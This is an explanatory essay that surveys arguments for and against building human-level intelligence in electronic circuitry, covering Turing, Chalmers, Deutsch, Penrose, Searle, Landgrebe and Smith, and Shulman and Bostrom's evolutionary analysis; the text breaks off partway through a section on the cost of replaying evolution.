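# Whether human-level intelligence can be recreated in electronic circuitry, and why the usual answer is "sooner or later"

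## What the question asks and how the usual argument runs

A machine would have human-level intelligence if it performed at least as well as a typical person across nearly all cognitive tasks, including following a story or learning an office job from the person who is leaving it. People have asked whether electronic hardware could do this for about as long as there have been electronic computers, and a common answer, especially among engineers, is "sooner or later". The reasoning is that the brain is a physical system, evolution produced it without planning, and engineers can plan and have faster parts to work with. This argument doesn't depend on how good today's AI systems are, and people already held the view when the best computers could barely play chess.

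### Performance, inner workings and consciousness

"Could a machine be as intelligent as a person?" can be a question about performance, inner workings or consciousness. The first is whether the machine could do what people do as well as they do it. The second is whether it would get its results the way a brain does. The third is whether it would feel anything at all. The answers can differ for the same machine. A pocket calculator is better than anyone at long division, but nobody thinks it works like a brain, and hardly anybody thinks it feels anything.

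The mathematician Alan Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, proposed judging machines by performance. He replaced "Can machines think?" with a game in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman and tries to tell which is which. A machine then takes the man's place, and Turing asked whether the interrogator would go wrong as often as before. He considered it a very strong objection that a machine might unfairly fail the game because it does something that deserves to be called thinking but differs greatly from what a person does. He replied only that nobody need worry about this if a machine does play the game well. The neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson would not grant that a machine equals a brain until it wrote a sonnet because of emotions it felt. Turing agreed that consciousness is mysterious, but he did not think anyone had to solve the mystery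 before answering the question about performance.

The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, turned Turing's preference into a stipulation. For the purposes of his argument, he measures intelligence wholly by behaviour, meaning a system's physical outputs, and by dispositions to behave. The dispositions matter because they cover what a system would do with questions nobody has yet asked it, whereas a recording of clever answers can't respond to new questions. The stipulation sets aside consciousness, understanding and intentionality (the property thoughts have of being about something). John Searle and Ned Block had argued that a system could duplicate human behaviour and still lack a mind. Chalmers thinks they are wrong, but his argument doesn't require him to show it, because he defines intelligence by outputs. He adds that machines with apparently superintelligent outputs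 would transform the world whether or not they had minds. A critic who takes understanding to be part of what "intelligence" means can fairly object that Chalmers is discussing something else, though outputs are still what matter to someone wondering whether a machine could do their job.

The questions of performance and consciousness may be less separate than the stipulation suggests. In global workspace theory, consciousness is where the brain's specialised modules share information and call on each other for help. Scientific American's *Building Intelligent Machines Helps Us Learn How Our Brain Works* compares this to a company's staff meeting. The theory includes the conjecture that high-level intelligence depends on consciousness. If so, a machine that matched people might need something that serves the same function. Whether a machine could match people would still be a meaningful question,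 but a "yes" would also bear on the question about consciousness.

It is also unclear what to measure. A blogger at Rationally Speaking (2009) heard Chalmers give an early version of the argument and complained that he would not define "AI". The published paper defines it as artificial intelligence at least equal to an average human's, which assumes that people and machines can be placed on a single scale. Chalmers grants that the scale may not exist and shows how to restate his argument in terms of particular capacities, such as programming skill. A standard that requires a system to do "nearly all" tasks doesn't need a single scale either, but it leaves unclear whether a system that can prove theorems but can't run a small shop for a month would qualify.

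### Parts of brains and parts of computers

A neuron is a cell specialised for signalling, and a human brain has tens of billions of them. A neuron collects signals from other neurons, and if their combined effect passes a threshold, it sends a spike, a brief electrical pulse that runs along a fibre to other cells. A given neuron's spikes are all about the same size, so it conveys information mostly by whether and when it spikes. Neurons connect at junctions called synapses. At most synapses, an arriving spike releases a chemical that makes the receiving neuron more or less likely to spike. The strength of this effect changes with experience, which is a large part of how brains learn.

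A transistor is a tiny electrical switch in which a voltage at one terminal controls whether current flows between two others. A few transistors wired together make a logic gate, whose output is on or off according to a fixed rule about its inputs. In *The Computer & the Brain*, the mathematician John von Neumann (1958) gives the rules for adding two binary digits. The sum digit is 1 if the digits differ, and the carry digit is 1 if both are 1. One kind of gate follows the rule for the sum and another the rule for the carry, and a circuit with enough of these gates can add numbers of any length. Multiplication and division need longer patterns of the same sort. Von Neumann lists electromechanical relays, vacuum tubes and transistors among the components used in digital machines by then, and the rules of addition were the same in all of them.

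The units of an artificial neural network resemble biological neurons only in outline. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds the results and passes the total through a simple function to the next units. Training adjusts the weights to improve the outputs. The name misleads people about the hardware, because in most such networks the units are calculations that an ordinary chip performs, not electronic neurons.

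With these parts an engineer could try to copy a brain or to match its abilities by other means. Copying, called brain emulation, means simulating a brain's internal processes in enough detail to reproduce its approximate behaviour. This would require very fine measurements of a real brain, but no theory of what makes brains intelligent. Matching a brain's abilities requires no scan, but it does require a design or a procedure that arrives at one. Chalmers mentions writing the program by hand, machine learning, and artificial evolution, in which programs vary and the better ones survive; he doubts only that hand-written programs will succeed. In an essay on the website Edge, the roboticist Hans Moravec passes on a rule from Valentino Braitenberg, who both analysed small nervous systems and designed artificial ones, that it is usually easier to compose a circuit that behaves in a certain way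 than to work out how an existing circuit does it. Partly for that reason, Moravec expected other methods to succeed before copying did. The case for human-level AI needs only one route to work, so an objection to copying, such as that no scanner will ever capture enough detail, leaves the other routes open.

### The argument in five premises

People seldom state the argument in full. The think tank Foundation for American Innovation's *Why AGI Is Closer Than You Think* fits much of it into one bullet point, which calls the brain an "existence proof" that a blind process of optimisation can yield general intelligence. Written out, the argument has five premises:

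1. The brain is a physical mechanism. Its parts follow physical laws, and nothing outside those laws contributes to what it does.
2. Computation can do what the brain does. A digital computer with enough memory and speed, and the right program, could perform as well.
3. A blind designer found human intelligence, so engineers can find it too. Natural selection has no foresight, plan or goal, and engineers have all of these.
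4. Electronic hardware escapes many of biology's limits, such as the size of the skull, the supply of food and the slowness of nerve signals.
5. Work on the problem will continue until it succeeds.

Premise 1 shows that some arrangement of matter can have human-level intelligence, because one already does. The argument needs premise 2 to show that electronics can have it too. If both premises are true, human-level AI is possible, in the sense that no law of nature forbids it.

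That is a weak sense of "possible", because the right program could exist among all the programs that anyone could write without anyone ever finding it. Premise 3 adds that a search with no intelligence behind it did once find a design. Premise 4 concerns computing resources, since a computer that took a thousand years to answer each question would satisfy premise 2 but be useless. "Sooner or later" requires all of these premises and premise 5, because people might never build a machine even if they could. Chalmers allows for this with the phrase "absent defeaters", where a defeater is anything, from a disaster to a decision to stop, that keeps intelligent systems from using their capacity to create others.

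Chalmers gives two separate arguments for the same conclusion. His emulation argument uses the first two premises, and his evolutionary argument uses the third. When the question is about electronic circuitry, though, the evolutionary argument also needs premise 2. Evolution worked with living cells, and if cells do something that no circuit can do, its success is evidence only about what can be made out of cells. This is less of a problem for Chalmers, because he does not require an AI to be a computational system.

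### From Turing to Chalmers

Turing admitted in 1950 that he had "no very convincing arguments of a positive nature", but his paper already contains several premises of the usual argument. Charles Babbage's Analytical Engine, a nineteenth-century design, would have computed with wheels and cards, so Turing concluded that the electricity nerves and computers share is a superficial likeness. He also proposed to program something like a child's mind and educate it, with an experimenter's judgement replacing natural selection. He hoped this would be faster than evolution, since an experimenter who finds the cause of a weakness can probably think of a remedy. Von Neumann estimated in *The Computer and the Brain* that neurons were far more numerous than the components of the computers of his day and used far less energy, but were much slower and less precise; Understanding Society's *Von Neumann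 on the brain* (2015) collects these estimates. Moravec's *The Role of Raw Power in Intelligence* (1976) put evolution at the centre of the argument. Intelligence had appeared in octopuses and crows as well as in mammals, and he thought this "should give us great confidence" of achieving the same in short order. He believed progress had disappointed because computers were about a million times too weak. A reader whose *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976) survive in a file with the initials JMC doubted that even a billion times more power would be enough with the ideas then current, but believed that existing computers could already reach human level if programmed well enough. Both therefore thought human-level machine intelligence was possible, and disagreed about what was missing. In 2010, Chalmers set the reasoning out in numbered steps, so that an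 opponent would have to say which one to reject.

The predicted dates have moved a good deal. Turing expected that in about fifty years an average interrogator, after five minutes of questions, would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying the machine. Moravec thought in 1976 that electronics could close the million-fold gap within a decade. Chalmers argues only that human-level AI will arrive "before long", by which he means within centuries, although he put the chance of it arriving before 2100 at somewhat over one half. Missed forecasts cannot disprove a claim with no date, which is a reason to be a little suspicious of "sooner or later". Chalmers partly concedes this, writing that the long run of failed predictions in AI, many of them reasonable at the time, should make everyone revise their prior beliefs significantly. He still thinks the balance favours eventual success.

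### A compact modern version

AI Impacts (2022), a research project on the future of AI, gives a ten-step version of the argument on a page it labels incomplete. This version is about "superhuman" AI, a higher bar than human level, meaning a set of systems that match people at virtually every task and clearly surpass them at some. The project argues in steps 1 to 7 that people could create such systems, and in steps 8 to 10 that they will.

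AI Impacts begins with the existence of human brains. No single brain can do every task as well as the best person at that task, so one brain does not prove that a machine could, but the human population as a whole does, provided that the cost of a task is the labour of the person who does it and not the upkeep of the species. If the standard is a typical person, this complication mostly disappears, since one ordinary brain already performs at that level. AI Impacts then gives reasons to think that people are not near the limit of possible performance. Nobody can beat a competent human at noughts and crosses, but Go can be played much better than humans play it, and even a task that people do perfectly could be done faster or more cheaply. Machines would also be free of limits on energy and head size, and engineers could copy and edit them far more easily than brains.

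The most useful step in the argument is to distinguish what can exist from what people can create. Any ten minutes of water flowing over Niagara Falls is physically possible, because it has happened. But people may never be able to reproduce those ten minutes on purpose, because nobody can work out the position of all that water, and the smallest error in setting it up would soon grow. AI Impacts holds that these obstacles do not seem to apply to intelligence, but says little about why. A plausible reason is that many different machines might count as intelligent, whereas only one arrangement of water would count as that stretch of Niagara. People already create human brains by having children, but as AI Impacts notes, this does not straightforwardly imply that they could create other kinds of intelligence.

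AI Impacts bases the step from "could" to "will" on financial incentives. It argues that superhuman AI should be worth at least as much as the global labour market, and that its makers could expect to keep a substantial part of that value, as the makers of other commercial software do. It considers this step relatively uncertain because social or legal consequences might cancel the incentive.

The ten steps cover three of the five premises (the physical brain, the advantages of hardware and the motive to keep working). They leave out evolution's blindness and include no direct argument that computation can do what a brain does. The closest is the observation that AI systems in 2022 could already recognise images and write human-like language at some level of performance, so it would be somewhat surprising if human-level performance at those tasks needed methods so different that they were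 impossible. AI Impacts itself treats this as weak support.

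## Could a computer do what the brain does?

Chalmers's emulation argument supplies the step that AI Impacts leaves out. It has three premises:

1. The human brain is a machine.
2. Before long, people will have the capacity to emulate this machine.
3. If people emulate it, there will be human-level AI.

He concludes that, absent defeaters, there will be human-level AI before long.

Chalmers defines a machine as a complex system whose parts follow laws and affect one another in lawful ways. Every organ appears to be a machine in this sense, and he sees nothing in biology or physics to make the brain an exception. Anyone who disagrees has to think that something besides physical law affects what neurons do. Cartesian dualists believe that a nonphysical mind does this. Chalmers has some sympathy for dualism about consciousness, but he finds little evidence for this strong form of it. He adds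 that people might be able to emulate or create even a nonphysical process, though he doesn't consider the matter entirely settled. If such a process exists and nobody can reproduce it, no electronic hardware will match a person. Turing replied in theological terms to a religious version of this objection, which holds that thinking belongs to the immortal soul. He wrote that an omnipotent God could give a soul to an elephant if he saw fit, and so presumably to a machine.

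Chalmers gives two reasons for thinking that people will be able to emulate the brain. First, computers can in principle simulate microphysical processes as closely as anyone likes, and a close enough simulation of a machine's microphysics is an emulation of the machine. Second, researchers keep getting better at understanding and simulating biological machines, with no limit in sight. Only the second reason supports his claim that emulation will come "before long". When the critic Arkady Plotnitsky objected that the brain might be too complex, Chalmers replied with "seat-of-the-pants estimates" that he admits are not science. He allowed until the end of this century for simulating individual cells and their connections, a second century for any remaining structure, and a third for the body and its surroundings.

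The last premise is nearly true by definition, because Chalmers measures intelligence by behaviour. But a brain with no body and nobody to talk to would show little interesting behaviour, and critics have argued that human intelligence depends on embodiment and culture. Chalmers replies that engineers could put the emulation in a robot or simulate its surroundings too, though this would take more computing power.

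### Universal machines

Chalmers's point of principle rests on a mathematical discovery of the 1930s, that one machine can do the work of every machine in a very broad class. Turing explains it with a wheel that clicks between three positions, moving once a second unless a lever stops it. A lamp lights in one of the positions. One table gives the next position for each combination of present position and lever setting, and another shows when the lamp is lit. Anyone with both tables can predict the wheel indefinitely. A digital computer can do the same by storing the tables and looking up the entries, whatever the wheel is made of. This works for anything that jumps between a limited number of distinct states, which Turing calls a discrete-state machine. Digital computers are themselves discrete-state machines, so any one of them can mimic any other if it has enough storage and speed and the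 right program. Turing therefore calls them universal.

Turing knew that the brain is not a discrete-state machine. The size of a nerve impulse varies continuously, and a small difference in the impulse reaching a neuron may make a large difference to the impulse that leaves it. He replied by considering a simpler continuous machine, the differential analyser. A digital computer couldn't predict exactly what a differential analyser would print when asked for the value of pi, but it could pick at random from 3.12, 3.13, 3.14, 3.15 and 3.16, choosing 3.14 a little over half the time. An interrogator would then find it very hard to tell which machine had answered. If the question is about performance, the computer only has to give the right sort of answer, which it can do without matching the analyser exactly.

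Present-day neuroscience gives some support to Turing's description of nerves. In *Neural Hardware for the Language of Thought*, the philosopher Piccinini (2025) argues that nervous systems encode information in a nondigital form. He thinks this refutes the theory that thinking consists of digital operations on language-like symbols, in a brain organised much like an ordinary computer, but he still holds that neurons compute. Even if the brain is not a digital computer, a digital computer might still be able to simulate it, just as forecasters use digital computers to simulate the weather.

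Turing and the logician Alonzo Church had conjectured that a universal machine could compute anything people would naturally regard as computable. In *Quantum theory, the Church-Turing principle and the universal quantum computer*, the physicist Deutsch (1985) turned this into a claim about nature, proposing that a universal computer, working by finite means, could perfectly simulate any finite physical system that could exist. A simulation is perfect in his sense if no experiment on the inputs and outputs could distinguish the computer from the system, even statistically. A computer works by finite means if, at each step, only a finite part of it changes, the change depends only on a finite part, and the rule for the change can be written down in full.

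Turing's machine fails this test if classical physics is true. A classical system has a continuum of possible states, but the possible inputs to a Turing machine form a list, and even an infinite list cannot include every point of a continuum. A Turing machine can only approximate the system in finer and finer steps. Deutsch therefore described a universal quantum computer and showed that it can perfectly simulate any physical system with a finite-dimensional state space, roughly one in which measurement can distinguish only a limited number of states. He wrote that the question of whether all finite systems in nature are like this "must remain open" until physicists know more, but he found some encouragement in the thermodynamics of black holes. If that theory is right, a system enclosed by a surface of area *A* has at most exp(*Ac*³/4*ħG*) distinguishable states, where *c* is the speed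 of light, *ħ* is the reduced Planck constant and *G* is the gravitational constant.

Deutsch insists that his principle is empirical. Calculators work because the laws of physics happen to allow objects that behave like arithmetic, and it is logically possible that physicists will one day find an object that computes something no Turing machine can. Universality therefore supports the emulation argument about as strongly as any well-tested physical principle could, but it doesn't prove that the brain is computable.

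### Time, memory and measurement

Turing stated universality with the proviso "considerations of speed apart", and he might have added memory. A network of 300 parts, each either on or off, has 2³⁰⁰ possible states, or about 10⁹⁰, so a complete table of its behaviour would have more entries than there are atoms in the observable universe. Programmers instead store the present state of each part and a rule for how it responds to the others, which takes hardly any memory for 300 parts. But to do this they have to know what the parts are and what rules they follow.

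It is unclear which parts of a brain a simulation would need to represent. A simulation that treats neurons as the smallest parts takes far less computation than one that follows every molecule, but it will go wrong if the molecular details it leaves out affect behaviour. Deutsch's principle covers even the worst case, so it implies little about the computing resources a simulation would need. For a sphere with a radius of 10 centimetres, his formula for the number of possible states has an exponent of about 10⁶⁸, so specifying one state could take around 10⁶⁸ bits. The Earth has only about 10⁵⁰ atoms. A real brain occupies a minute fraction of these states and must take far fewer bits to describe, but an estimate of how many fewer has to come from neuroscience, because Deutsch's principle does not provide one.

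An emulation also needs a starting point, so somebody has to measure a brain. Turing observed that moving one electron by a billionth of a centimetre might decide whether an avalanche kills a man a year later. If brains are at all like that, no emulation could follow a particular person's thoughts for long, however good the scanner. Chalmers requires only approximate patterns of behaviour, though. If the same woman drinks an extra cup of coffee one morning, her day will go differently in a thousand small ways, and she will be no less intelligent. The measurements need only be good enough to give a brain that works, and nobody knows how good that is. (How far modellers have got with real nervous systems comes later.)

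### Gödel's theorem and non-computable physics

J. R. Lucas argued in 1961 that Gödel's theorem shows people are more than machines. The theorem establishes that any sufficiently powerful and consistent logical system contains statements that cannot be proved or disproved within it. Turing had discussed this objection in 1950, using a related result of his own about computers.

For any machine M that answers yes-or-no questions, an engineer can build a second machine, D, that runs a copy of M on the question "Will D ever answer yes?" If M answers yes, D stays silent forever, so M was wrong. If M answers no, D answers yes, so M was wrong again. M can avoid a mistake only by never answering, but then D waits forever and never answers yes, so the correct answer is no. A person watching can work this out, but M cannot state it. Because this works for any machine, people may seem able to do something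 that no machine can.

The flaw in this argument is that the person can be sure the answer is no only if she is sure that M never makes mistakes. If M reasoned exactly as she does, she would have to be sure that she never makes mistakes either, and people aren't entitled to that confidence. Turing made much the same point when he remarked that we give wrong answers too often to be very pleased at a machine's fallibility. He also pointed out that nobody had offered any proof that the human intellect is free of such limits, and that a person who beats one machine in this way has not beaten all of them at once. Another machine, if told that M never makes mistakes, could also work out that the answer is no.

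Roger Penrose accepts that the brain is a mechanism but holds that it relies on quantum processes that no algorithm can reproduce. Chalmers doesn't require an AI to be computational, so he can reply that engineers might build artificial systems that exploit the same processes. He gave a similar answer to the philosopher Selmer Bringsjord, who holds that human minds are more powerful than Turing machines. Chalmers sees little reason to believe this, but if it is true, something in nature must give minds that power, and he sees no obvious reason why engineers couldn't use it too.

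This works as a defence of AI in general, but much less well for electronic circuitry, because if Penrose is right, every program on every conventional chip will fall short of a person in some respect. Engineers would need a device that used the same physics as the brain, and that device might or might not be electronic. Deutsch's work makes Penrose's position harder to hold. A universal quantum computer may be faster than a Turing machine at some tasks, but Deutsch showed that it computes exactly the same functions of whole numbers. Finding ordinary quantum effects in neurons would therefore not be enough, and Penrose needs physics beyond the quantum theory Deutsch used. The standard here is also an ordinary person's performance, and it is hard to think of anything in an ordinary person's working day that would require a non-computable function.

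### Skills that nobody can write down as rules

Another old objection is that humans can't be machines because they cope with situations for which they have no rules. Turing's example is a set of traffic lights that shows red and green at once. A driver may decide that stopping is safest, but stopping may cause trouble later, and no list of rules could cover everything that might happen. Turing agreed that no list could be complete, but he rejected the conclusion. He distinguished rules of conduct, which a person can consciously act on, from laws of behaviour, which are laws of nature as they apply to a body, and a driver who follows no rule when the lights fail is still subject to those laws.

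Hubert Dreyfus developed the objection in *What Computers Can't Do*, first published in 1972, when most AI researchers were trying to write down knowledge as symbols and logical rules. He held that this approach was bound to fail because human thinking doesn't follow a logical pattern, and the thoughts people can state are the end product of a small part of what goes on in their minds. As Chalmers notes, the brain could still be a mechanism that works by other processes, such as those in neural networks. A neural network on a chip does follow rules, but they are rules for multiplying and adding numbers, not for deciding when to brake. If Dreyfus is right, programs built on symbols and logical rules won't work, but his objection doesn't apply to other kinds of programs, let alone to electronic hardware in general.

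### Systems too complex to model

Landgrebe and Smith, in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, credit Dreyfus with having been right about symbolic AI, but they want to rule out much more. Jobst Landgrebe runs an AI company and Barry Smith is a philosopher, and together they argue that nobody will ever engineer a machine with the general intelligence of a crow, let alone a person. They accept that the brain obeys the laws of physics. In simplified form, their argument is:

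1. The only way to engineer human-level intelligence is to emulate the human neurocognitive system in software.
2. To emulate a system's behaviour in software, people need a mathematical model that predicts what the system does.
3. Nobody can build such a model of a complex system.
4. The human neurocognitive system is a complex system.

They call a system complex if its behaviour depends on more than its last few steps and if averaging it over time and space loses information. Turbulent flow is one of their simplest examples. An approximate model of such a system is useless, they say, because its results diverge exponentially from reality. They compare human-level AI to a perpetual motion machine and think overcoming the obstacle would take a greater advance in mathematics than the invention of calculus.

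In *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, the computer scientist Rapaport (2023) distinguishes two claims within the third premise: that nobody currently knows a mathematical method for modelling complex systems well enough, and that no such method can exist. Landgrebe and Smith need the second claim, but Rapaport finds that their evidence supports only the first. Turing proved a real impossibility result about machines that answer questions by assuming that the machine exists and deriving a contradiction. Landgrebe and Smith offer no such proof. They repeatedly write about what "existing" or "known" mathematics can do, and for the future they rely on the opinions of Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg. Rapaport also notes that a textbook they cite on complex systems describes such systems as algorithmic.

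Rapaport's other criticism is stronger, because it would hold even if mathematics never improved. Landgrebe and Smith ask for a model that predicts accurately, but a machine doesn't need one to have human-level intelligence. People don't predict conversations or traffic exactly either, and they get by with partial and often mistaken pictures of the world. Rapaport adds that human intelligence covers a range, and a machine only has to fall somewhere within it. A weather model can't predict whether it will rain in Leeds on a given day six weeks away, because small errors grow too fast, but the weather it produces for that day is still plausible. Similarly, a brain model that diverged from its original could still be a working brain.

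The premise that emulation is the only way is also doubtful. Rapaport likens it to claiming that nobody can reach the Moon because no ladder is long enough, when people can go by rocket. Turing had already allowed for machines that work even though their builders, who developed them largely by experiment, cannot satisfactorily describe how. If Landgrebe and Smith were right on every point, they would have ruled out human-level intelligence in any software. Their argument would not technically cover an electronic circuit that copied the brain without running a program, but its designers would probably need the same unobtainable model.

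### Turing's Wager

Turing gave a reason to doubt that anyone could work out the brain's rules by watching what it does. He set up a small program on the Manchester computer that answered one sixteen-figure number with another within two seconds. He defied anyone to learn enough from the replies to predict the answer to a number they hadn't tried, and suggested a thousand years as a reasonable time limit. Trying all 10¹⁶ numbers at two seconds each would take over 600 million years. Later writers named the argument Turing's Wager and applied it to neuroscience, arguing that if nobody can recover such a small program from its behaviour, nobody will recover a mathematical model of the brain that way.

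Turing was defending machines when he wrote this. His opponents claimed that people follow no complete laws of behaviour, and he replied that failing to find such laws proves nothing, since researchers would also fail to find them for a machine that certainly has them. The Wager does count against any plan to reconstruct a brain purely from recordings of its inputs and outputs. It counts much less against emulation, which involves measuring the brain's parts directly. Chalmers thinks that brute-force emulation could succeed without much theoretical understanding, and that researchers might develop the theory afterwards by experimenting on the emulation. Training a neural network or running an artificial evolution doesn't require inferring the brain's rules at all. The Wager therefore casts doubt on one research method and has no bearing on what electronic hardware can do.

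### Understanding, consciousness and life

John Searle's Chinese room, from 1980, is probably the best-known objection to machine minds. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a rulebook. People outside pass in questions in Chinese, and he matches the symbols against the book and passes back replies that Chinese speakers find as good as their own. Searle concluded that the man understands nothing, and that a computer running the same rules wouldn't either. Many critics reply that the understanding belongs to the whole system, of which the man is only one part. Searle answered that the man could memorise the book and still not understand a word of Chinese.

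We don't need to settle this dispute to ask whether a computer could perform as well as a brain. Searle's story assumes that the room gives excellent answers, so he is denying that it understands, not that it behaves intelligently. He also accepts that brains are part of nature, and Rapaport quotes his remark that our bodies, with our brains, are machines. Searle observed that a simulated rainstorm leaves nobody wet, which is true, but simulated arithmetic gives real sums. Rapaport argues that an emulation can be the real thing when it copies something informational, and he thinks cognition is informational. Someone who doubts this about understanding can still accept it about a diagnosis or a chess move, which is equally useful whatever produced it.

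Searle called his position biological naturalism, the view that consciousness is a product of the brain's biology, as digestion is of the stomach's. In recent years the neuroscientist Anil Seth has argued that consciousness may depend on being alive, and the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith has tied minds to metabolism, the chemistry by which living cells maintain themselves. They are mainly concerned with experience, and Seth treats intelligence as a separate matter. Biological naturalism is therefore compatible with a machine that is as capable as a person but feels nothing.

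Biological naturalism is an objection to capable machines only if human-level performance requires consciousness, or if metabolism contributes something to behaviour that circuits can't supply. The conjecture from global workspace theory would supply the first claim. But a workspace that shares information between modules is a form of organisation, and engineers could copy it whether or not it made anything conscious. Metabolism does affect what neurons do, but a modeller could include fuel levels and waste products in the simulation. This would make the simulation bigger, not impossible. Metabolism would rule out a simulation only if it had an effect that no computer could calculate, which would be a case of the non-computable physics that Penrose's argument requires.

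### Replacing a brain one neuron at a time

Many people who believe that a mind could run on electronics base that belief on a thought experiment. Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, considers people who gradually replace parts of their brains to match the speed and capacity of nonbiological systems. In the usual version of the thought experiment, a surgeon replaces one neuron with an electronic device that responds to every incoming signal exactly as the neuron would have, with the same timing. The neighbouring neurons receive the same signals they would have received anyway, so they behave as before, and the patient's speech and movements don't change. The surgeon then replaces the remaining neurons one by one. By the end, the skull contains only electronics, and the patient's behaviour has not changed at any stage.

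The experiment is an argument for substrate independence, the claim that a capacity depends on how a system is organised and not on what it is made of. The material must still be able to support that organisation, which custard, for example, could not. Whether electronics can support the brain's organisation is a separate question, and the experiment assumes that they can by giving the surgeon a device that matches the neuron. Its conclusion is that if matching parts exist, nothing about the whole brain is left for biology to explain, at least as far as behaviour is concerned.

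The obvious objection is that an electronic device might not match a neuron. Besides exchanging spikes, neurons release and absorb chemicals, respond to hormones, grow and lose connections, and are affected by other cells around them. A replacement would have to do whichever of these things affect behaviour. A small circuit might be enough if only a few do, but if many do, the device would need chemical machinery as well as a computer. In the extreme case, only another neuron would fit the space and the power supply. A surgeon then couldn't use an electronic replacement, but a programmer could still simulate the chemicals along with everything else, since the simulation doesn't have to fit inside a skull. Some critics object that the energy needed makes substrate independence false in practice, which is a question about the resources computing requires.

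Someone who agrees with Penrose can object earlier in the argument, by denying that any device built from ordinary circuits could match even the first neuron. A biological naturalist can accept every replacement but say that the patient's experience fades along the way, while the patient still insists that nothing has changed. Chalmers disagrees. He holds that a system which duplicates a brain's internal computational structure, as well as its outputs, also duplicates the important inner aspects of its mind. But even if he is wrong and the experience does fade, the patient can still do the same work.

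## The argument from evolution

The evolutionary argument rests on how brains came to exist, so it requires neither a brain scanner nor a theory of the brain. Moravec compared the case to flight. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, quote his remark that birds, bats and insects "clearly demonstrated the possibility before our culture mastered it". Birds showed that the laws of nature allow heavier-than-air flight, and Moravec meant his examples of crows and octopuses to show the same about intelligence.

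The analogy with flight shows that engineers can reach the same result as evolution by different means, since aeroplanes have no feathers and don't flap. It is less useful for predicting timing. People had watched birds for many thousands of years before the Wright brothers flew in 1903, and they could not have worked out from the birds how long the wait would be. The standard for success in flight is also very low. The Wrights' first flight counted even though it lasted only twelve seconds, but a machine that could do only twelve seconds of office work would not have human-level intelligence.

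Chalmers states the argument in two premises, that evolution produced human-level intelligence and that if evolution could do so, people can produce AI before long. The second premise relies on the advantage that foresight gives engineers. He notes that one could resist the argument by claiming that evolution had supernatural help, relied on a nonmechanical process, needed enormous luck, or needed a history too complex for anyone to duplicate.

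To clarify the dispute, he adds the words "mechanically and nonmiraculously" to both premises. Anyone who believes in supernatural help or freakish luck must then reject the first premise, which is a claim about the past, and the second becomes easier to accept. The change doesn't answer the objection about a complex history, because an entirely mechanical history can still be far too long to repeat. How much this matters depends on whether engineers would have to repeat it, and Shulman and Bostrom split the argument in two at this point.

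### Two versions of the argument

Shulman and Bostrom call the first version the argument from problem difficulty. It uses evolution only as evidence of how hard the problem is:

1. Evolution produced human intelligence.
2. If it did, then human intelligence is not hard for evolution to produce.
3. If it is not hard for evolution, then human-level AI is not extremely difficult for engineers.
4. If it is not extremely difficult for engineers, they will probably build it before too long.

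The conclusion is that engineers will build human-level AI before long, by whatever method they like. This amounts to claiming that people could find the right program among all those practical hardware could run. That depends on facts nobody knows, such as whether a chain of small improvements leads from simple programs to intelligent ones.

The second version, the argument from evolutionary algorithms, does specify a method. A genetic algorithm carries out the artificial evolution that Chalmers mentions. It scores each program in a varied population on some test, discards the low scorers, makes altered copies of the rest and repeats. This version keeps premises 1 and 2 and adds that computers will soon be fast enough to repeat, on a human timescale, all the selection that led to human intelligence. If so, people could breed human-level AI without understanding how it works.

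Both versions depend on premise 2, which would be false if intelligence arose on Earth only by an extraordinary fluke. Whether it did is a large subject of its own. Even if it didn't, each version has another premise that needs defending.

### What the first version assumes about engineers

Premise 3 compares two kinds of search, evolution and human engineering, and either can do better depending on the problem. Shulman's talk slides, *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?*, list fire, supersonic flight and nuclear fission as hard for evolution but relatively easy for a modern civilisation. Evolution tries small random changes to what already exists, across huge populations and many generations. People have theory, planning and foresight, but much less time and fewer resources. Evolution has also done things that engineers have not. Every mouse grows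 from a single cell and heals its own cuts, and engineers have never built a machine that does both.

Shulman treats the effort evolution needed to produce a feature as an upper bound on how hard that feature is to engineer. If intelligent search is much faster than blind search, engineers should need far less effort than that. He adds that the speedup may vary from problem to problem. This matters because evolution ran for billions of years over a whole planet, so the bound doesn't show that a laboratory could produce intelligence within a five-year grant unless the speedup for intelligence is enormous.

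Moravec was confident that human-level intelligence can be recreated in electronic circuitry. In his essay on Edge, he estimated that the largest nervous systems doubled in mass about every 15 million years, from a fraction of a microgram half a billion years ago to several kilograms now. He thought that human devices were growing in complexity about 10 million times as fast, because foresight and culture allow bigger and quicker steps. Where insight failed, he expected trial and error to be enough, with sales determining which robots led to new ones, much as survival did for animals.

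His figures for nervous systems are consistent with each other, since half a billion years allows about 33 doublings, or roughly a 10-billion-fold increase. But they measure the quantity of nervous tissue, and a sperm whale's brain is several times the size of a person's. He compares this growth with the growth in the power of personal computers, which is also a quantity. Neither figure shows how fast people find good designs, and Chalmers thought in 2010 that the main bottleneck was software and that nobody had come close to finding the right algorithms.

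Shulman and Bostrom therefore argue that premise 3 needs evidence from outside the evolutionary argument. Optimism about human problem-solving in general, or about AI researchers in particular, has to rest on something other than the history of life on Earth. They also point out that if AI researchers are good enough at finding clever tricks, they could solve even problems that are extremely hard for blind evolution, which would make the evolutionary argument unnecessary.

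So evolution can change the mind only of someone with moderate confidence in engineers. She thinks they can usually solve problems that yield to gradual improvement, but tend to get stuck where partial solutions are useless. It matters a great deal to her which kind of problem intelligence is, and if premise 2 is true, she can learn this from evolution. An enthusiast doesn't need the information. A pessimist who thinks engineers are hopeless at building anything like a mind won't be moved by it, since she already knew that nature had produced minds without them.

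### The cost of replaying evolution

The second version avoids relying on engineers' insight by relying on computing power instead, and Shulman and Bostrom estimate how much it would take. They leave out most of the history of life. Computers run on electricity, so nobody has to reinvent the chemistry by which cells get their energy, although this may have taken up a large part of all the selection there has ever been. They start from nervous systems, which are less than a billion years old. (Eric Baum, whom they cite, argues that some of the relevant progress came earlier, in the way the genome itself is organised. Programmers would have to supply that progress themselves.)

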